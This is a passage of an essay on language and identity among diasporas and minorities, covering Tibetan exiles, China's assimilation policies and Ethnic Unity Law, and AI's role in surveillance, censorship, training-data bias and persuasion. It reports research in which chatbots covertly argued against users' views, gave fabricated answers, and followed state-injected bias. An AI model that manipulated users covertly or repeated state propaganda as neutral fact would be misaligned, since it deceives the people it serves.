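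Most Polish Americans also lost their language. About nine million people report Polish ancestry, but only about half a million speak Polish at home, and many of these are recent immigrants. Most of the great-grandchildren of the people who protested over Września assimilated in America, whereas Prussian schools failed to assimilate most of the Poles they taught. A diaspora that loses its language can still send money and lobby its government in English, as the Irish did, but it becomes less able to write for people at home or understand what they want.

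Exiles also depend on governments with other interests. Sweden recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia and handed over the Estonian gold it held, about a quarter of the country's reserves. Secret police can also exploit exiles' wish to help. In the early 1950s, Polish exiles and Western intelligence services sent couriers and more than $1 million to an underground army in Poland that the Polish security service was secretly running. The service revealed the deception on the radio in December 1952. It later placed an agent, Andrzej Czechowicz, inside Radio Free Europe, where he worked for about six years.

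### The Tibetans in India

The Dalai Lama, then Tibet's political and religious leader, fled to India in 1959 after an uprising against Chinese rule failed. About 80,000 Tibetans followed. The exiles' Central Tibetan Administration, based in Dharamshala, runs settlements, clinics and schools, although no government recognizes it. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister at the time, agreed to separate schools where Tibetan children could learn their own language and history. Many of these schools teach in Tibetan in the early years and in English later.

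The Dalai Lama introduced elections in 1960 and gave up his political role in 2011, which made the exiles less dependent on one man. Tibetans in nearly 30 countries now vote for their leader, according to *CTA preliminary election results demonstrate Tibetan commitment to democracy* (International Campaign for Tibet, 2026). *President Penpa Tsering re-elected with decisive mandate* (Nyidon, 2026) reports that 51,140 of 91,042 registered voters took part in the preliminary round in February 2026. Penpa Tsering won a second term with 61%, because a candidate who passes 60% in that round wins outright (Central Tibetan Administration, 2026).

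The Tibetan community in India is shrinking. A 2009 survey by the exile administration counted about 128,000 Tibetans outside Tibet, 94,000 of them in India. Recent estimates for India are closer to 70,000. Before 2008, two or three thousand people a year escaped from Tibet, many of them children whose parents sent them to the exile schools. China has since tightened the border, and now a few dozen at most arrive each year. With fewer pupils, some schools have merged or closed.

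Many Tibetans have moved from India to the West. In the Tibet Times' *Tibetan Election Results 2025-2026* (2026), 39% of the votes for the two main candidates came from outside India, Nepal and Bhutan. In 2009, only about 15% of exiles lived outside those countries. Voters are not a perfect guide to population, but the shift is large. A child in Toronto may have a weekend Tibetan lesson instead of the Tibetan classmates and neighbours of an Indian settlement.

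Host governments can also restrict what exiles do. In August 2026, Phayul's *Election Archives* reported that Nepal had cancelled an international conference on Tibetan studies under pressure from China.

The Dalai Lama turned 91 in July 2026. Tibetan Buddhists believe he will be reborn and that senior monks must then find the child. In July 2025 he announced that only his foundation, the Gaden Phodrang Trust, could recognize his successor. China insists that the search take place within its borders and that its government approve the choice. Penpa Tsering told a news agency in November that the Dalai Lama expects to be reborn in "a free world". Penpa Tsering thinks Chinese officials believe that if they control the succession, "they can control the whole of Tibet" (IANS's *China wants to control next Dalai Lama* (2026)).

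China has done something similar before. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognized a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, the second most prominent figure in his school of Buddhism. Chinese officials took the boy away and installed another, and the first has not appeared in public since. There may well be two rival Dalai Lamas after the present one dies.

The United States supports the exiles' position on the Dalai Lama's succession, and a 2020 law provides for sanctions on Chinese officials who interfere in it. The United States and China were still at odds over the succession in late November 2026, according to Andhrajyothy's *దలైలామా వారసుడిని నిర్ణయించేదెవరు?* (2026). Singh (2026), in *The Reckoning Deferred*, argues that the choice of successor will force governments to take, in effect, a position on Tibet's political status, which they have avoided by talking about human rights. They might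 still avoid it by treating the choice as a matter of religious freedom.

Even if monks quickly find a child to succeed the Dalai Lama, he will need close to twenty years to grow up and finish his training. The exiles can elect a political leader in the meantime, but Tibetans inside Tibet can't vote for that leader, and many of them are devoted to the Dalai Lama.

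## Assimilation in Xinjiang and Tibet with modern technology

In Tibet and Xinjiang, the Chinese government is targeting nearly every carrier of Tibetan and Uyghur language, memory and identity at once. Bismarck went after schools and priests but left Polish mothers alone, and the Soviet government let Estonians teach Estonian children in Estonian. Chinese officials intervene in schools, homes, mosques, monasteries and phones, and reach exiles through their families.

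The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. The 2020 census counted about 11.6 million of them in Xinjiang, 45% of the population, and 10.9 million Han, China's ethnic majority. More than half of China's roughly seven million Tibetans live outside the Tibet Autonomous Region, in neighbouring provinces. Communist forces took control of Xinjiang in 1949 and of Tibet in 1950–1951.

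Mao's government gave Xinjiang and Tibet autonomy on the Soviet model, but only in name, according to *UN experts warn new 'ethnic unity' law in China* (2026) by ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva. After the Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its republics, some Chinese scholars concluded that such a system was dangerous. International Campaign for Tibet's *New PRC Ethnic Unity and Progress Law Enforces Assimilation of Tibetans* describes how the sociologist Ma Rong argued from 2000 onward for weakening the tie between each minority and its region. In 2012 a senior Party official, Zhu Weiqun, warned that as long as an ethnic group exists, "its consciousness will not disappear".

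Violence strengthened the case for a change of policy. Tibetans protested across the plateau in 2008. Riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han by the official count, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more at a railway station and a market in 2014. The government presents much of what it has done in Xinjiang since then as counter-terrorism.

### Schools

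Many Uyghur and Tibetan children used to spend most of primary school learning in their own language. Since about 2017, schools in Xinjiang have taught almost entirely in Mandarin, the national language, and Tibetan schools increasingly use Mandarin for everything except Tibetan lessons. In 2021 the education ministry told kindergartens in minority areas to use Mandarin too. Kindergartens can help change a community's language, as Hebrew kindergartens did in Palestine.

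Many of these children also sleep at school. The Tibet Action Institute, an exile campaign group, used official statistics for the Tibetan areas to estimate in 2021 that at least 800,000 Tibetans aged 6 to 18 were boarders, about 78% of Tibetan pupils of that age. The education researcher Gyal Lo, who visited more than 50 boarding preschools before leaving China, estimates that at least 100,000 four- and five-year-olds board too. His figure is much less certain because he extrapolated from the places he saw. In 2023, UN experts gave a figure of about a million Tibetan children, which is close to the sum of the two estimates and probably not independent of them.

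The German researcher Adrian Zenz calculated from education documents that the number of boarders in the first nine grades in Xinjiang rose from about 500,000 in 2017 to 880,500 in 2019. These figures include Han children, so they don't show how many Uyghur children board.

None of these figures separates children who go home every weekend from those who go home only in the holidays. In a 40-week school year, a child in the first group spends about 200 nights at school and a child in the second about 280. Either way, parents have far less time to talk to their children, and much of that time falls in the holidays.

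The government says that boarding is voluntary and that distance makes it necessary. Chen and Shan (2026), in *Officials elaborate on Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law, dismiss 'assimilation' allegations*, quote a pupil at Lhasa Middle School whose home is eight hours away by car. Distance is a problem on a thinly populated plateau, but officials made it worse by closing village schools and merging them into larger ones in the towns. Distance is also a poor reason to board four-year-olds, because teaching them takes little more than a room and a teacher.

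Parents have few alternatives. In 2023 two UN committees urged China to abolish what they called coerced boarding and to allow private Tibetan schools. The next year, the authorities closed a well-known private school that a monk had founded three decades earlier at Ragya, in Qinghai province.

### Homes

From 2017 the Xinjiang authorities sent huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to camps that they called vocational training centres. Nobody outside the government has a full count. An exile television station in Istanbul broadcast a leaked table that listed about 892,000 detainees in early 2018. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an activist network, asked people from eight villages in southern Xinjiang how many of their neighbours had disappeared, and scaled the answers up to about a million. These two very different methods gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody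 has authenticated the table, and eight villages are a small sample.

Better evidence came in 2022, when researchers published files a hacker had taken from police computers. In one southern county, more than 12% of adults were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law* (Criner and Szadziewski, 2026) reports survivors' accounts of indoctrination, forced labour, torture and forced sterilization. China denies such abuses and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated". But by then many people were in ordinary prisons instead of camps. Official reports show that prosecutors in Xinjiang charged about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021.

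Detention keeps parents from teaching their children. Documents from Yarkand, another southern county, list more than 9,500 pupils who had at least one parent in detention in 2018. Some lived with relatives, and others went to state boarding schools.

Officials also visited families that were still at home. Under a campaign called "Becoming Family", more than a million government employees, about one for every ten or eleven Uyghurs, paired up with local households. By 2018 they were staying for at least five days every two months. The visitors taught Mandarin and brought gifts, but they also noted whether the family prayed or kept a Quran, and they could ask the children. As guests at the dinner table, they could overhear parents more easily than the neighbours whom parents feared in Stalin's Moscow.

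Xinjiang's birth rate also fell, from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, according to official figures. The government says it only enforced family-planning rules equally and that women now have more freedom to choose, but Uyghur women abroad describe forced sterilizations and contraceptive implants.

### Mosques and monasteries

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, compared satellite images of 533 mosque sites in Xinjiang for a 2020 study. It found that 170 mosques had disappeared since 2017 and another 175 had lost features such as domes or minarets. If the same shares hold for all of the roughly 24,000 mosques in the official total, about 16,000 had been demolished or damaged. China replied that it had replaced unsafe buildings and merged small mosques. The images don't show why a mosque came down, or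 whether people still pray in those left standing. Xinjiang also bars people under 18 from mosques, so families can't rely on mosques to help teach their children.

In Tibet, officials have mostly tried to control monasteries from within. Since about 2012, government committees have helped run those in the Tibet Autonomous Region. Polish priests under Bismarck could rely on their parishioners for support against the state, but a monk in Tibet may share his monastery with the officials who supervise him. Officials require monks to denounce the Dalai Lama, and people can go to prison for keeping his picture. At Larung Gar, a huge Buddhist centre in Sichuan, the authorities also expelled thousands of monks and nuns in 2016 and 2017 and tore down their homes.

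### Exiles and their relatives

Because the authorities can't arrest most exiles, they put pressure on them through their relatives. In early 2018, police in Xinjiang detained about two dozen relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington who had reported on the camps. Other exiles describe video calls in which a parent asks them to stop protesting while a policeman sits nearby. In some calls, the police offer news of a brother in return for information about other Uyghurs. Tibetans abroad report similar calls.

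Many exiles stop phoning home to protect their families. This breaks a link that *Kultura* and Radio Free Europe could rely on, since Poles who listened to the station did not usually endanger their relatives. The loss of contact also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what is happening, because relatives are among their main sources.

### The Ethnic Unity Law

On 12 March 2026 China's legislature passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to Dang (2026), in *China*. It took effect on 1 July. Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, sets the final Chinese text beside two earlier drafts. In translation, the provisions that matter most to carriers are:

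| Article | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 15 | Schools must use Mandarin as their basic teaching language, and the state is to see that preschool children learn it. The state also promises to protect the learning and use of minority languages. |
| 16 | Schools must use the national textbooks. |
| 20 | Parents must teach children to love the Communist Party, the country and the Chinese nation, and must not instil ideas harmful to ethnic unity. |
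| 22 | Governments must promote neighbourhoods where ethnic groups live and study together. |
| 31 | Nobody may make or spread content that undermines ethnic unity. Internet companies that find it must remove it, keep records and report it. |
| 40 | Nobody may obstruct a marriage because of ethnicity, custom or religion. |
| 54 | Citizens may report acts that undermine ethnic unity. |
| 63 | People and organizations abroad are liable if they undermine China's ethnic unity or create ethnic division. |

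The first draft, of September 2025, only set goals for how well children should know Mandarin. Legislators added the rule on teaching in Mandarin that December. Article 20 stayed the same throughout and sets no penalty. No article defines which ideas harm ethnic unity, so a parent might be breaking the law by saying that Tibet was once independent, or that the village school was better when it taught in Tibetan.

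Article 40 protects couples from relatives who object to a mixed marriage, as many countries' laws do. But it could also be used against a community that tries to keep marriage within the group, a practice that helped Jews preserve their traditions.

The International Campaign for Tibet compares Article 54 to the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976, when children denounced their parents, and claims the Party wants to enlist children again. The article lets any citizen report such acts but doesn't mention children, so the claim is a prediction about how officials will use it. Even so, parents may well become more careful in front of their children.

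In April, eight UN human rights experts told the Chinese government in a letter that the law could turn regional experiments into national obligations. They feared officials might punish parents just for teaching children their own culture, language or religion. ISHR notes that China had already jailed the Tibetan language campaigner Tashi Wangchuk and the Uyghur scholar Ilham Tohti for ethnic separatism under older laws. At a UN meeting in June, Tibetan and Uyghur representatives urged governments to press for the law's repeal, according to The Straits Times' *China's new ethnic unity law legalising cultural 'erasure', minorities warn at UN* (2026).

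Chinese officials reject the word "assimilation". At a press conference that month, Bayanqolu, who chairs the legislature's ethnic affairs committee, invited critics to visit minority regions and see the progress. Officials also said that nearly 50,000 people had commented on the drafts. *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (Zhang, 2026) emphasizes shared prosperity and the fight against poverty. The law also bans discrimination against any ethnic group and keeps the system of regional autonomy.

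Part of this defence is reasonable. A young Tibetan who speaks no Mandarin has little chance of a good job in a Chinese city, and many parents want their children to learn it, as Irish parents wanted theirs to learn English. But schools could teach Mandarin thoroughly as a subject and still teach mathematics in Tibetan. The promise to protect minority languages is also hard to enforce when people who complain that it has been broken risk being charged with separatism.

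Benno Weiner, a historian of modern China and Tibet, doubts that the law itself changes much. In NPR's *Under China's new 'unity' law, Tibetans fight to preserve language and culture* (2026), he describes it as a summary of an existing trend. Earlier rules on ethnic unity support his view. A Tibetan prefecture in Yunnan adopted such rules in 2010, and the Tibet Autonomous Region followed in 2020. But the law does extend the policy to minorities that had avoided its harshest effects, and it gives cautious local officials a reason to be strict.

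Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, note that Article 63 applies "at least on paper" to foreigners as well as citizens. Hong Kong's national security law has a similar clause, and since 2023 the city's police have offered rewards for the arrest of activists living abroad. Few democracies would extradite anyone for criticizing China's ethnic policy, but a warrant under such a law can still stop people from travelling to countries friendly with China, and it gives the police a legal reason to question their families.

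### Phones, cameras and a police database

Xinjiang's surveillance system began with a great deal of human labour. In the year to July 2017, the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs. Police built small stations every few hundred metres in the cities, stopped people at checkpoints and searched their phones. They also collected fingerprints, iris scans and DNA samples, often during what they called free health checks.

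The police combine much of this information in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which they introduced in 2016. Meta-Guide's *China's AI strategy* (2026) lists cameras, checkpoints, vehicle tracking and electricity records among the platform's sources. In 2019 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officials used with the platform. The app listed 36 types of people for officials to watch for, including those who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their front door or collected money for a mosque with "enthusiasm". When the system flagged someone, an official had to investigate and enter the result.

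Much of this surveillance was simple. The program raised an alert if a person left the area without telling the police, or if someone else was using their phone. These alerts did not require understanding what people said or thought.

Leaked police bulletins show how an alert could end in detention. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. The police sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention. Under another bulletin, officials had to investigate about 40,000 users of a file-sharing app one by one and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to the camps.

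A separate leaked list names more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Human Rights Watch found that the stated reasons mentioned terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of cases. Others had studied the Quran without permission, travelled, or repeatedly switched off their phones. The police detained one woman for links with a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

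Phone searches were just as indiscriminate. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi ran almost 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones, looking for any of about 50,000 listed files. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860. More than half of the matching files that Human Rights Watch could identify were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

The system may still have worked as a means of control despite these errors. If people can't tell which habit will attract attention, they may give up many harmless ones, including calls to relatives abroad. But the research on backlash suggests that this kind of suspicion also hinders assimilation. According to Meta-Guide, the technology companies Huawei and Megvii tested a camera system in 2018 that could raise a "Uyghur alarm" when it identified someone as Uyghur. The alarm would have flagged even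 Uyghurs who spoke perfect Mandarin and were loyal to the Party.

### What AI adds

Oliver Lopez, a student at the University of Edinburgh, wrote his essay for the China newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026, four months after the law took effect. He argues that a law covering every classroom, home and online message creates more work than human officials could do. He divides AI's part in enforcing it into policing, learning and producing.

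Policing means finding, deleting and reporting banned content, and predicting trouble. Article 31 requires companies to find, delete and report the content, and Article 52 calls on governments to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks". Censors can already search Chinese text easily, but a voice message in a Tibetan dialect has needed a listener who knows the dialect and has the police's trust.

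Software might replace many such listeners, though it would make mistakes. Suppose that seven million Tibetans each send ten messages a day, that one message in 10,000 breaks the rules, and that a program catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the permitted ones. Each day it would find 6,300 forbidden messages and raise about 700,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged message in 100 would be a real violation. Police could never investigate every flagged message, but they could let the program delete them all, and few of the people wrongly flagged would dare to complain.

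Lopez found that policing is still weaker than people assume. The Chinese models he tested wrote hate speech when he asked for it in Kazakh or Mongolian. This suggests that their makers have paid little attention to small languages, but a commercial chatbot's failure to refuse a request isn't direct evidence about police software. A model that writes hate speech in Mongolian may still recognize it when asked.

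AI systems learn to understand minority languages from text and recordings that the state collects. Article 15 provides a basis for this by promoting the digitization of those languages. Lopez thinks the state has made progress, but that this progress has not yet reached the models people use. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) has a chapter on surveillance of minorities. Korea JoongAng Daily (2025) reported that the think tank found the government is developing systems to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, across text, audio and video, and warned that China could export them.

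Companies are selling similar tools to the police. At a conference in Beijing, an executive told officers that his firm was working with police in minority regions and that its software understood more than 200 Chinese dialects and minority languages, according to Wang's *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. This was a sales pitch, and a program that works on clear speech in a test may do badly with two grandmothers talking over the noise of a television.

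The same technology can help a language. Phayul's *China accelerates DeepZang AI upgrades under 'ethnic integration' agenda* (2026) reported in October that China was speeding up work on DeepZang, a large language model for Tibetan. A good Tibetan model could translate medical advice, correct a pupil's spelling or read a story to a child whose parents never learned the script. But a model that can do this can also be used to search private messages for the Dalai Lama's name. Whoever runs it also controls how it answers a child's questions about the 1959 uprising. Unlike the printers of the Old Prussian catechisms, who had no way of knowing who read them, a chatbot's operator can record every question.

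Lopez's third category, producing, covers the material the government wants people to see and the intelligence it wants about them. Article 31 supports using AI for exchanges between ethnic groups and encourages companies to make works that show the unity of the Chinese nation. A government that once needed a Tibetan-speaking writer for each cartoon or news item could have software produce thousands. Courts may use the intelligence. In Global Issues' *'The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting'* (2026), an interviewee describes a Chinese system that analyses evidence and recommends criminal sentences, as well as prison cameras that track inmates' emotions.

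So far, though, most of the effects that outsiders have measured came from schools, police and detention. The mass internment of 2017–2019 took place before large language models were good enough to help the police much, and the stays in Uyghur homes relied on a million human officials. AI could make such control cheaper and help the government keep it up for decades, but nobody has yet measured its effect separately.

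### What people still pass on

In July 2026 Associated Press journalists met Kalsang Lhamo, a 73-year-old retired nurse in Lhasa who had spoken Tibetan all her life and was learning to write it. Her story, which NPR published, shows that some people value the script enough to learn it late in life. She studies at a centre for older adults that officials had chosen to show on a government tour, so her story is not evidence of secret teaching. The law's critics are more worried about children than about older people.

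A 19-year-old student told the same journalists that everyone in her ethnic group hoped to pass on their culture. She speaks Tibetan much of the time, but she and her classmates use Mandarin at school because they come from areas with different dialects. Boarding schools that bring together children from distant valleys probably encourage this, even if no teacher forbids Tibetan in the dormitory. If schools taught a common Tibetan standard well, students could speak it with each other instead of Mandarin.

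Mongolians have resisted more openly. When the authorities replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in some lessons in Inner Mongolia in 2020, parents kept their children at home and crowds protested. The government kept the change and removed Mongolian officials who had failed to enforce it. PEN America's *Save Our Mother Tongue* describes how Mongolians used WeChat, China's main messaging app, to share an audio version of a book by Lhamjab Borjigin. He had collected the memories of people who survived the Cultural Revolution, and books of this kind are banned. Unlike samizdat, a recording can reach herders who can't read, but WeChat's owner can delete it from every phone that depends on its servers.

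James Leibold, who studies China's ethnic policy, and Tenzin Dorjee of the Tibet Action Institute expect minorities to live "a double life of public conformity and private reservations". Many Estonians lived like this under Soviet rule, but they did not have officials staying overnight in their homes, as Uyghurs in Xinjiang have.

Nobody can measure how common such a double life is in Tibet or Xinjiang. Officials accompanied the Associated Press journalists throughout their visit, and no pollster can ask a Uyghur about independence without putting that person in danger. China's census records ethnicity but not the language people speak at home, so it does not provide the data on speakers' ages that revealed the decline of Irish. Former detainees and exiles can describe what they saw, but most left years ago and had stronger reasons to leave than their neighbours.

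It will take even longer to see the most important result, which is the language that Uyghurs taught only in Mandarin use at home once they have children. A Uyghur child who started a Mandarin-only primary school at six in the autumn of 2017 will not turn 18 until 2029.

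## What AI does now to teaching, news and small languages

Many children now ask a chatbot questions that they would once have asked a teacher or a grandmother. In the transmission model, the chatbot is one more influence from outside the family, but a single company's product can reach millions of children. The chatbot's answers depend on decisions that companies and governments make long before a child asks a question.

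### Where an owner or a state can step in

Chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. People can shape the answers at five points:

| Point of control | What people can change there |
|---|---|
| Training text | The web pages, books and articles the model learns from |
| Tuning | The kinds of answers the developer rewards in later training |
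| Instructions | Hidden text the operator adds to each conversation, such as an order to reply only in Estonian |
| Filters | Separate software that blocks questions or deletes answers |
| Permission | The models that companies may offer in a country at all |

A chatbot's instructions are the quickest part to change. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Replacing the training text means training the model again, which can take months. But a government with no power over the developer can still influence that text by filling the web with its own articles.

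China uses most of these controls. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes 2023 rules that require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to undermine national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. After a campaign in 2025, the internet regulator reported that one company had stopped using questionable sources of training text and that others had improved their filters.

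Developers elsewhere make political choices too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a Latvian company filters Russian state propaganda out of its model's training text. The developers argue that Russian websites mostly repeat the official view on some subjects because the law suppresses all others.

### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched any of about 730,000 articles scripted or selected by Chinese officials. About 1.6% of its 189 million documents matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

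To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a fairly small model that anyone can download. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models learn from, so Waight and colleagues compared models' answers in different languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants judged unlabelled pairs of answers. They found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. The team then studied 37 countries that are each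 home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English.

The comparison between countries can't prove that state media caused the difference, since people who write in different languages may disagree for other reasons. The training experiment makes that explanation more believable, although it used a much smaller model than the commercial ones. The original tests used older models, but the main findings held when the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones.

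Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in languages that have little text online and belong mainly to one country. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media websites supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in a large collection of training text, but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages.

Li and colleagues' figure of a sixth for the Uyghur web covers every government's media, not just Beijing's. About two fifths of the pages counted came from outlets they class as independent. They class the rest as controlled, but that category includes Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds. The Chinese figure probably understates the reach of state media. Waight and colleagues found only 12% of their matching documents on known government or news sites, so most of the copying had happened elsewhere.

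News publishers can make the problem worse by protecting their own work. In the English text, editorially controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, blocking the programs that collect training text. State media of all kinds still made up only about 0.2% of English pages. A model therefore has plenty of other text to learn from in English, but far less in Uyghur.

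An Estonian who read *Pravda* in 1980 knew it was the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. A chatbot can repeat a ministry's wording without naming the source, so a reader may take it for a neutral summary.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, including some on ethnic minorities, and repeated each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rates for the four Chinese models were 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. The five American models each refused less than 3% of the time. The version of ChatGLM tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which may explain its lower rate.

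The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so poor technology can't be the main reason. Asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than switching to an American model, which suggests that tuning and filters explain more of the refusals than the language of the training text does. But Pan and Xu compared existing models, so they can't prove that regulation caused the gap.

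Pupils may guess from a refusal that a subject is forbidden, but a false answer is harder to notice. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

These habits can also spread abroad. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some Chinese models still gave answers in line with Beijing's politics after Japanese companies retrained them.

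### What the persuasion experiments measured

A biased answer matters only if people believe it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy. Some talked to an AI system and others to an online worker, a professional fundraiser or one of 56 elite debaters. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters by about 8. AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as the fundraisers, once the researchers subtracted what people gave after a neutral chat.

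The AI's advantage came largely from speed. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A system limited to human speed and length made about 12, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

AI's effect had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. It had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

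Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. One likely reason the covert arguments had so little effect is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

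Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over outside them. But a school can make pupils sit through an hour of open argument, and a government with a monopoly on chatbots has no rival persuaders.

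Neither experiment measured how a child comes to feel Estonian or Tibetan. The participants already had opinions, and could also read newspapers and talk to friends. A child starts without a settled view and forms an identity over many years, partly from people they love. Evidence that a chatbot can change someone's mind about a tax doesn't show that it could change which people they think they belong to.

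The fading of the effect is only partly reassuring, because schools repeat their lessons. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Suppose a pupil has one such conversation a month, each moves the pupil's opinion by 13 points, and 40% of the total effect lasts until the next. Eventually, the pupil's opinion would be about 22 points above where it started after each conversation, and would fall to about 9 points above before the next. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up like this. Pupils might also learn the answers without believing them, as many Estonians did under Soviet rule. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief teaching about AI can help people resist its persuasion, but the government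 that runs the schools decides whether pupils get that teaching.

### Estonian and Chinese schools

Estonian pupils were using AI before their schools had agreed on what to do about it. In early 2024, 90% of upper secondary pupils in one study had used it for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers said they had never used it in their work. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers in another survey had used it, and most of those had used ChatGPT, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026).

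The Estonian government responded with AI Leap, a programme it runs with private companies. The Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* describes a plan to start with 20,000 pupils in September 2025 and add 38,000 a year later. According to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian think tank, the programme's app uses a ChatGPT model but asks pupils questions that lead them towards an answer instead of simply giving it. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

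Estonian has only about a million speakers, and Estonia has little choice of AI supplier. An education ministry official told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the ministry had looked for a European model and negotiated with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product wasn't ready. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on pupils' data. The Estonian Language Institute helps improve the models' Estonian, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Estonia can therefore choose its supplier and the models' instructions, but American companies still select most of the training text.

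In a risk assessment commissioned by Estonia's AI Leap programme (2026), University of Tartu experts warned that an app with too little grounding in Estonian materials could threaten the language and culture. They also described "value drift", in which an app under foreign control conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. But they noted that an app built in Estonia might be worse and less secure. They presented these as possible harms and did not claim that any had happened.

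Since September 2025, primary and secondary schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours a year about AI, or roughly one lesson every five weeks. National guidelines from that year bar primary pupils from using open-ended chatbots by themselves. The lessons probably matter less than the licensing rules, which restrict what pupils can legally use for their homework.

No study seems to have measured the effect of school chatbots on pupils' political beliefs or national identity in either country. The closest evidence comes from China's textbook reform, which changed students' political attitudes but did not use AI.

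### When people don't look for banned news

Censorship can work even when people have a way around it. In an experiment that began in 2015, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group free access to a tool that gets past China's internet blocks. Nearly half of that group never used it, and hardly any of the students who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

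Chen and Yang encouraged some of these students to read foreign news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. Many kept reading after the four months of quizzes ended. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more willing to pay for access themselves. They told their roommates only a little of what they had learned.

The students evidently lacked a reason to look, since they stayed interested once they had started. A chatbot that mentioned a banned event while answering an ordinary homework question might give pupils a reason to look, as the quizzes did. But if a licensed chatbot gave a smooth official answer, a pupil who would otherwise have searched further might be satisfied with it.

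### Tools that speakers control

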